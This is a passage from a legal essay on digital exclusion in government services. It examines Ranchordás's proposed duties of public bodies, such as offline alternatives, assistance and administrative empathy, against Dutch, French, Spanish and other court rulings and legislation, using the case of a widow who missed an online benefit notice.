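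The other is a missed notice, which is the widow's problem. The law generally requires an authority to deliver a notice properly, but not to ensure that anyone reads it. She might well have lost too if she had left a paper letter unopened for nine weeks. Ranchordás reports in the *Duke Law Journal* article that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted online notices as proportionate because so many people have internet access. That reasoning relies on internet access, the measure Ranchordás considers outdated, and the widow has access.

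The widow's due process argument therefore has to rest on the differences between a portal message and a letter. A visiting son may notice an official envelope on the mat, but the e-mail reaches only her phone and doesn't mention money, and she has to log in to find out more. Unlike many claimants, she can also argue that the authority already knew of the event that explains her silence, because her husband's death was its reason for recalculating her benefit.

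Michigan's unemployment agency had reason to doubt that anyone was reading the MiDAS notices it sent to dormant accounts. Ranchordás notes that the thirty days for an appeal had often run out before people saw the accusation. An authority in that position has little excuse for not trying a letter or a telephone call. This argument covers fewer people than a general claim about digital exclusion, but it doesn't require the creation of a new right.

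### Good administration and proportionality

Good administration requires public bodies to act carefully, fairly and proportionately, and to give reasons. A proportionate measure serves the public interest, goes no further than necessary, and does not burden people more than its benefits justify. Ranchordás applies this proportionality test to digital policies themselves. She observes that citizens' difficulties with digitalisation are slowly reaching judges and policymakers through due process and good administration rather than through equality law.

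This approach is attractive because the judge asks what the authority did and whether it had a good reason, so the widow doesn't have to belong to any group. It fits the view that anyone can become vulnerable, and it lets her challenge both the general policy and the decision in her own case.

Online notices save money, which is a legitimate aim. But the authority could probably keep most of the saving if it posted a letter only to people who had not opened the message after two weeks. If so, sending notices only online goes further than necessary. Deadlines for objections exist to give everyone certainty, and a neighbour who has started building under a permit has good reason to insist on the deadline. Nobody has relied on the widow's debt in that way, and a late objection would cost only the treasury, which had no right to the money.

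The flexibility of proportionality also makes outcomes hard to predict. Ranchordás accepts that states have considerable freedom to weigh limited funds against access to services, so one court may reject a policy that another would allow. Where parliament has fixed a deadline without exceptions, judges in many countries cannot set it aside merely because the result is harsh. Proportionality is still the most usable of her legal bases, because courts can examine the authority's choices without a theory of who counts as excluded.

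### What public bodies would have to do

Across her work, Ranchordás derives six main duties from these principles. Their legal standing varies a great deal.

| Duty | Legal standing | Effect for the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Offline alternative of equal value | Some laws keep an offline route; equal value is a proposal | She gets a letter and can object at a counter |
| Assistance | Mostly a proposal, with some support from the duty of care | Someone explains the decision and helps her object |
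| Plain and tested design | Mostly official guidance, with binding rules mainly on access for disabled people | The e-mail states the debt and the deadline |
| Leniency towards honest mistakes | Partly existing law, including the French right to make a mistake and Dutch rulings on late objections | The authority accepts her late objection |
| Impact assessments that cover digital exclusion | A proposal | The authority considers bereaved people before it launches the portal |
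| Right to human contact | A proposal from 2024 | An official looks into her case properly before the debt becomes final |

Ranchordás notes that tax law in many countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, still provides for offline alternatives. She thinks these should have the same value as the online service instead of being a last resort. In the longer 2020 paper, she asked only that people be able to avoid the technology as long as an offline alternative remains proportionate. The two standards can conflict. A counter that opens one morning a week may be all that a small town can reasonably afford, but it is worth less to the widow than a portal that is always open. A telephone number may be worth even less. In the *Duke Law Journal* article, Ranchordás reports that Michigan's agency failed to answer more than 90% of the calls to its helpline.

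Her descriptions of assistance are not entirely consistent. The 2020 paper says that the British policy of "assisted digital" helps people use an online service, and contrasts this with offering a telephone line or a counter. The 2022 chapter describes the same policy as providing several channels as well as extra help. The difference matters to the widow because under the first description she would get help logging in but could still object only through the portal, while the second would give her another way to object.

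Charities, libraries and other non-profit organisations provide most digital assistance, and some American programmes have support from technology companies with a poor record on privacy. In the 2024 chapter on the invisible citizen, Ranchordás objects that relying on relatives and volunteers reduces people's autonomy and privacy. Someone might, for example, have to show a neighbour what they owe. In her inaugural lecture, summarised in Tilburg University's *Digital government is blind to millions of 'non-average' citizens* (2024), she suggested making assistance available to everybody by default, for instance in a walk-in "citizen shop". People would then not have to prove they were vulnerable before getting help.

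Ranchordás points to British government design principles, under which designers should start with what users need, simplify as much as possible, and keep revising the service. She warns that a simple screen can hide what the system does with people's data. She finds more to admire in Estonia, where, according to the *Duke Law Journal* article, the law forbids institutions to ask people for information that a state database already holds. Such a rule would spare the widow some forms, but it would not have prevented her debt, which arose because an authority misused data it already had.

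The right to human contact is the newest and least developed proposal. Ranchordás calls it a first appeal, to be worked out in later research. By human contact she means "diligent, thorough, and meaningful interaction", and she adds that personalising every exchange would be unrealistic. The state would also have to create a procedure for contesting automated results, and officials could check those results against another system or investigation. The chapter doesn't specify who could claim the right, when they could claim it, or what would follow if an authority ignored it. The widow's case suggests that diligence may matter more than contact, since a simple check of the pension figures against the date of death would have caught the error without anyone speaking to her.

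### Administrative empathy

In the *Duke Law Journal* article, Ranchordás groups several of these duties under the name "administrative empathy". She defines it as a duty on public authorities to gather multiple perspectives on citizens' needs and to keep their dealings with citizens meaningful and inclusive. Empathy here means understanding someone else's situation and does not require officials to feel sorry for them.

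Before any decision on a case, an authority would use empathy in choosing whether to automate a service, how to design the website, and what human contact to keep. After a decision, officials would reconsider circumstances that the system had missed, and courts would do so under stricter conditions. They might forgive a missed deadline, allow more time for evidence or hold another hearing. They might also make the authority prove its software's findings, which could have stopped many Robodebt demands.

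Ranchordás finds support in *Henderson v. Shinseki*, a 2011 US Supreme Court case. A mentally ill veteran of the Korean War had missed a 120-day appeal deadline by fifteen days, and the justices unanimously refused to treat the deadline as an absolute bar. The case gives her only limited support, because Justice Samuel Alito relied on the law governing veterans' benefits, which requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to help claimants with their evidence and give them the benefit of the doubt. The widow would need a similarly generous statute, or a judge willing to go further without one.

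Beck and Ranchordás later gave empathy a softer role, as a public value that should guide officials in the same way as fairness and efficiency. They argue that it helps an authority fulfil its duty of care, for example by adapting an explanation to the person who needs it. But they also write that empathetic behaviour may be enough to make many people feel heard even when the decision stays the same. One of their examples is a Dutch research funder that used to tell applicants they had failed if their number wasn't on a list of winners, and has since improved its letters. Kinder letters are worth having, but a widow who gets one still owes €1,400, a debt that an authority applying the 2022 version of empathy could have cancelled.

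Their example from Bangladesh is more promising. Senior civil servants there act as "mystery shoppers", trying services outside their own ministry without official privileges, and then review their own agency's services with that experience in mind. An official who has got stuck on a form knows where it fails, and fixing it helps people the official will never meet.

### Consistency, cost and mass effects

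If leniency depends on the official, two widows with the same excuse may get different answers. Ranchordás takes this objection seriously, citing research by Didde Cramer Jensen and Line Pedersen, who found that officials' capacity for empathy and citizens' attitudes towards them both affect discretionary decisions. She also mentions the concern that officials may empathise only with people who resemble them. A well-spoken widow might then get a second chance that a recent migrant would not. Beck and Ranchordás add that officials would have to judge who deserves sympathy, that understaffed offices have little time for sympathy, and that constant exposure to other people's troubles can exhaust staff.

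In the 2024 chapter, Ranchordás replies that tailored solutions should remain exceptional and proportionate, because administrative law also has to be consistent and efficient. She says that granting many exceptions and longer deadlines would not solve the problem. Beck and Ranchordás likewise want empathy to guide policy in general rather than individual cases.

The reply limits favouritism but is hard to reconcile with her account of vulnerability. Bereavement, one of her standard examples, happens to nearly everyone. If it justifies an exception, exceptions will be common, and if it doesn't, few other misfortunes will justify one. A general rule would avoid this problem. Whenever an authority learned of a death in a household, it could send its decisions on paper and suspend deadlines for, say, three months. Every bereaved household would get the same treatment, and officials would not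 have to assess anyone's grief. The rule would also fit the inaugural lecture, in which Ranchordás preferred to build human diversity into the ordinary service.

Cost is harder to assess because Ranchordás does not estimate it for any of the duties. A counter becomes more expensive per visitor as fewer people use it, and she says that efficiency must remain central to administrative law. But some duties cost far less than others. A letter to people who have not opened a message costs little more than the postage, while a national network of citizen shops needs premises and staff. Closing a counter can also save less than it appears to, because libraries and relatives take over some of the work and officials have to deal with the resulting mistakes. Without figures, the proportionality argument is much stronger for the cheap duties than for the expensive ones.

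Another objection, from the European debate about automated decisions, is that individual rights may not be able to enforce these duties, even if the duties are desirable. The right to good administration mainly protects people once an authority is dealing with their case, but the authority makes the important choices earlier, when it selects its data and software. A single bad choice can harm thousands of people. If the software counted the pensions of dead spouses in every case, for example, and one widow objected successfully, all the others would still be in debt. Courts would struggle with thousands of separate claims, and many people would lose too little to make a claim worthwhile. The objection is even stronger for digital exclusion, because the people harmed are often the least able to complain.

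The impact assessments that Ranchordás proposes would help an authority find such problems before they affected anyone. She thinks they should perhaps be compulsory in many situations, but does not say who would carry them out. An authority that assesses its own project has an incentive to play down the faults. Critics of the individual approach would instead require an independent body to license the system in advance. They would also require an authority that learned of a harmful error to correct it for everyone affected, without waiting for claims. That duty would particularly help the widow, because another person's complaint could lead to her debt being cancelled even if she never opened the message.

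## What courts, ombudsmen and legislators have required

Courts and legislators have accepted several of the duties Ranchordás argues for, though usually on narrower grounds than hers and rarely because they saw digital exclusion as unequal treatment. The legal authorities she cited in 2022 give her fairly weak support, but there are stronger ones, most of them from 2021 or later.

### The Dutch rulings on missed alerts

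The 2022 chapter relies heavily on two rulings by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. As Ranchordás describes them, they concerned decisions that authorities announced only through a government portal. The court was strict in 2017 with people who missed the deadline for objecting, but seemed more lenient in 2020.

The cases were about something else. Drahmann (2020), an administrative lawyer at Leiden University, published the later ruling with a commentary. Two people owned a flat in Amsterdam, and the city allowed someone to turn the three floors above it into five homes. The law only required the city to send the permit to the applicant, but the city also published it in the national gazette and on two websites. The owners relied on an e-mail service that alerts people to permits near their address, and they had ticked every box for such permits.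 The city filed this one under "other", in a category meant for things like opening hours and household waste. No alert came, and the owners' objection arrived eighteen days late.

The Council of State excused the delay because the owners could not be blamed for leaving that box unticked. In the 2017 case, the alerts had failed because the link between the city's website and the national one had not worked properly for a long time. The court still held that the man should have checked the city's website himself, even though a city employee knew that he objected to the building work. Drahmann sees no reason why a citizen should bear the risk of a broken link but not the risk of a wrong category. The court also repeated its 2017 rule in 2020 without rejecting it, so Drahmann thinks nobody can be certain that it changed its position.

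These people had no trouble using the internet. The 2020 ruling is useful because it supports leniency when the authority has made the mistake, but it has little bearing on people who cannot cope with a portal. It would not have helped the fictional widow, because her e-mail arrived and she overlooked it.

### Meaningful contact, cash and identity cards

In 2018 the Council of State, in its advisory role, published an unsolicited, non-binding opinion on how digitalisation affects the rule of law. The Council argued that citizens should keep meaningful contact with public authorities, and Ranchordás also reads the opinion as a call to limit automation. The opinion is the closest thing in the chapter to the right to human contact that she proposed in 2024.

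The clearest case of exclusion Ranchordás cites concerns payment rather than online portals. In 2015 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public bodies, considered one against the city of Leiden, where residents had to pay for municipal services by card or request them online. By Ranchordás's account, the Ombudsman applied the principles of good administration and found that the policy harmed older people and others for whom cash still mattered. They had no other provider to turn to. The case supports both the duty to keep an offline alternative and her argument that citizens differ from customers. However, the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and paying by card takes far less skill than claiming a benefit.

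The Irish government made its Public Services Card compulsory for a range of services beyond welfare payments. In 2019, the data protection regulator accepted the card for the welfare department's own payments but objected to making people get one for other public bodies' services. It also found that the department had told people too little about what happened to their data. Ranchordás writes that the regulator found no legal basis for the system, which is broader than the actual finding.

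The case was under appeal when she wrote. The department dropped the appeal in December 2021 and accepted that other public bodies could not insist on the card. In June 2025 the regulator fined the same department €550,000 over the facial matching it used to register people, and gave it nine months to find a legal basis or stop. None of this depended on whether people could manage the registration, so if parliament supplied the missing legal basis, those who cannot get through the procedure would be no better off.

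Ranchordás also reports that in 2016 the Mexican Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring companies to upload their accounts to a government portal, because parts of the system were in English. The court relied on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to find out what the law demands of them. This case is more useful to her than the Irish one because the court treated incomprehensible instructions as a legal defect, which gives some support to the duty of plain design. But a company that cannot read English is only partly comparable to a claimant who struggles to read at all.

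### The message box ruling of 2021

The chapter omits a much better authority, a ruling of 9 September 2021 by the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security. The case concerned a couple whose state pension supplement was stopped by the pension office because they spent more than thirteen weeks abroad. They applied again after coming home. The office asked for more information and closed the application when none arrived in time.

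The office sent that decision to the husband's digital message box. He had activated the box two years earlier but had not ticked a separate option to receive an e-mail whenever a message arrived. For those two years the office had sent him everything by post, and it did not tell him that it was switching to the box. Its caseworkers chose between post and box for each message without any guidelines. The husband objected nearly seven weeks late.

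Drahmann (2021), in *Verschoonbare termijnoverschrijding en de berichtenbox*, reads the judgment as one of principle, because the tribunal set out general considerations before it turned to the couple. The tribunal found that digital messaging had been too demanding for many citizens, because some lacked the skills and others depended on helpers whom they could not properly supervise.

The tribunal drew evidence from the Nationale ombudsman's investigations, including *Hoezo MijnOverheid* (2017), a report on the message box. The Ombudsman had advised the interior ministry to write to everyone who had not linked an e-mail address to their account. It had also advised the ministry to watch for accounts that nobody visited while new messages were waiting, and to reach the owners some other way.

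The tribunal based its decision on the authority's duty of care and on the right of access to a court. When someone agrees to digital messages but has not asked for e-mail alerts, the authority must check once, for example by letter, whether the person intended this. If it has not checked, the person may still object within six weeks of learning about the decision. Courts had normally allowed only two weeks. The six-week rule does not apply if the authority shows that the person knowingly declined alerts or had opened the message box without reading the message. Two weeks after this ruling, the tribunal applied the exception to a man who had read earlier messages in his box and could have known that a decision was coming.

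Ranchordás had written that she knew of no case giving legal meaning to digital inequality, and this case comes close to doing so. The court treated weak digital skills as legally relevant among people who were formally connected. It did not rely on equality law, so a software engineer who forgot to tick the box would also have won. This fits her idea that anyone can become administratively vulnerable.

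The ruling still doesn't cover the widow's case, because her alerts were switched on. She would probably do better relying on a more recent change. Since January 2024, the highest Dutch administrative courts have given more weight to personal circumstances when deciding whether to excuse a late objection.

### Can the state insist on the online channel?

The French government made online applications compulsory for several kinds of residence permit, and associations and lawyers' organisations challenged the rules. On 3 June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the government may make online procedures compulsory if it preserves normal access to the service and the effective exercise of rights. Whether it has done so depends on how complicated the procedure is, what is at stake for applicants, how the digital tool works, and whether the people concerned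 have difficulty getting online or using online services.

The court counted trouble with using a service separately from trouble with reaching it, which is very nearly Ranchordás's thesis. For residence permits, it required the authorities to help applicants and to provide another route for anyone who still could not apply because of the online tool's design or operation. It annulled the rules to the extent that they offered no such route, and a 2023 decree added one, an in-person appointment.

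Of these cases, the Conseil d'État's judgment gives the firmest support for an offline alternative, but only as a fallback for applicants who have tried to apply online, with help, and failed. This is well short of what Ranchordás wants, which is for offline channels to have the same value as online ones.

Legislation can easily undo a victory of this sort, as it did in Spain. A 2019 finance ministry order required everyone to file income tax returns electronically, and an association of tax advisers challenged it. The Supreme Court annulled the requirement in July 2023, ruling that the ministry could not turn taxpayers' statutory right to deal with the administration electronically into a general duty without specifying which taxpayers it covered and why. That December, the government amended the income tax law by decree to allow compulsory electronic filing as long as the tax agency gives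 personal help to people who need it.

The Spanish taxpayers won because the ministry had added a condition that parliament had not imposed. That argument no longer applied once the statute included the condition. People with weak digital skills could still get assistance, but they could no longer choose which channel to use.

### The French right to make a mistake

In her longer 2020 paper, Ranchordás presents a French law of 10 August 2018 as a model of leniency. She says it allows citizens to make one administrative mistake in their lives without legal consequences. The law is more generous than she describes in one respect and much less generous in another.

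Article 2 covers a person who breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual slip when reporting their circumstances. The authority may not penalise them if they put things right, either unprompted or within the time the authority gives them. "First time" refers to the particular rule, so someone who has already benefited can benefit again after breaking a different one. The wording does not appear to limit the protection to a person's first factual slip. The protection does not apply if the authority proves bad faith or fraud. It also excludes some penalties, such as those required by EU law and those that protect health, safety or the environment.

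However, the law removes only the penalty. Someone who received too much money because of a mistake still has to pay it back. This is about right for a claimant who types a wrong figure in an income field. She repays the excess, but the authority cannot treat her as a fraudster unless it can show that she meant to deceive it. The widow gains nothing, because she broke no rule and the law does not reopen deadlines.

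A right to make mistakes might not have protected many parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, because a court might not have treated the repayment of a whole year's benefit as a penalty. The right needs a proportionality rule as well, or an authority can do the same damage through measures that don't count as penalties.

The French government also set up a website that explains common mistakes in simple terms. In 2020, Ranchordás thought it was too early to tell whether any of these measures would reduce digital exclusion.

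### The Dutch duty of support

The Netherlands has the most complete legislation. The Dutch government first intended to make it easier to require electronic communication, according to *Zorgplichten in het bestuursrecht* (2024), a volume on duties of care in administrative law. An early draft included a duty of care, but only for cases in which people could no longer use paper. After criticism in the public consultation and from the Council of State, the government reversed the default, so that an authority can require digital communication only where a statute expressly says so.

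The Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (2022), the version of the bill that went to the Dutch senate and became law in 2023, opens by requiring public bodies to give people appropriate support in their dealings with them. This general duty has applied since 1 January 2024 and covers dealings on paper and at counters as well as on websites. It is probably the closest any statute comes to the duty of assistance that Ranchordás describes.

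Each public body largely decides what counts as appropriate. Van der Velden and Noto (2023), in *Thema Kennissessie Zorgplicht*, a presentation for the association of Dutch municipalities, explain that this can vary with the service, the technology and the users, including their capacity to act. The duty can therefore in principle cover someone who understands a letter but cannot face answering it.

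Under Gemeente Delft's *Nota Zorgplicht van de Wet modernisering elektronisch bestuurlijk verkeer* (2025), support is appropriate when people can successfully complete their business with the authorities. This is a demanding test because it depends on results. Anyone can walk in to the city's information desk with a question, but people who want to arrange something at the city office need an appointment. Partner organisations, including a library help point and a team that fills in forms with people, provide much of the personal help. The neighbouring Gemeente Zoetermeer (2025) sums up its approach as digital where possible and personal where necessary.

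All this resembles the walk-in help that Ranchordás has recommended, but it also depends on libraries and local organisations, which she would rather the state did not use to avoid its own responsibility. The article that creates the duty also sets no consequence for failing to meet it. A court could perhaps take poor support into account when someone misses a deadline, but the text provides no remedy for a claimant who got no help.

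The rules on messages are more precise, and most of them took effect on 1 January 2026 under the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 22 oktober 2024* (2024). An authority may send someone a decision electronically only if that person has expressly agreed. When it puts a message in a portal, it must send an alert within 48 hours, unless the person has declined alerts. If it sends no alert, it cannot hold a missed deadline against the recipient. The authority must also prove that it sent the message. Since 2025, any question on a form that is not needed for the decision must be marked as optional.

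From 1 January 2027, an alert must also either open the message or state what kind of message it is, what its legal consequences are and when any deadline expires. The widow's e-mail told her only that she had a new message. That is still lawful in the Netherlands in 2026, but from January she would have to receive something that mentions a decision about her benefit and a deadline. The rule would cost little, and it would keep more people from missing their chance to object than most of the more ambitious proposals would.

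But the act allows other statutes to depart from the ban on compulsory digital communication and from the need for consent. Several do, including the law on taxes and the law on income-related benefits, which covers housing benefit. The widow therefore has no guaranteed choice of channel, although the duty of support and the rules on alerts still protect her.

The act also gives everyone a right to send official messages to an authority electronically, but the benefits office is again an exception. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Tijdelijke regeling gefaseerde inwerkingtreding artikel 2:13 Awb* (2025) exempts it until 1 January 2027 for a long list of messages, including objections, requests to postpone repayment and replies to a proposed fine. The office already accepted applications online, so for most of 2026 someone could claim housing benefit through the website but had no right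 to contest a debt there. The ministry says the office needed more time to set up the channel. People with weak digital skills lose little by this because paper remains available, but it does suggest that an authority builds its systems for applications first.

### Promises without a date

European law adds little so far. The EU institutions signed a Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles in December 2022. Under Article 7, everyone should have online access to key public services, and nobody should have to provide data more often than necessary. The article does not provide for a choice between online and other channels, and the declaration creates no enforceable rights.

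In the Netherlands, a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services recommended reforming the General Administrative Law Act, which governs most dealings between citizens and authorities, to introduce more personal contact. One member reminded the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that parliament had then added demands for a right to make mistakes and a requirement of understandable language. The same member complained that the bill to strengthen the act had been missing for years, though it was finally in the coalition agreement.

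Funding for assistance is also unsettled. The 2023 act lets the interior minister fund municipalities to help people with digital government. In a 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government treats the library help points as part of a wider question of legislation. It planned to finish talks with municipalities about local support and its funding by the end of September 2026.

The reform bill has been delayed again. The interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament on 23 June in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that consultation advice and tests of whether agencies could carry out the bill gave reason to revise important parts of it. The government would introduce it in stages to take more account of what those agencies can manage. Heerma did not say which parts would change, or when parliament would see them.
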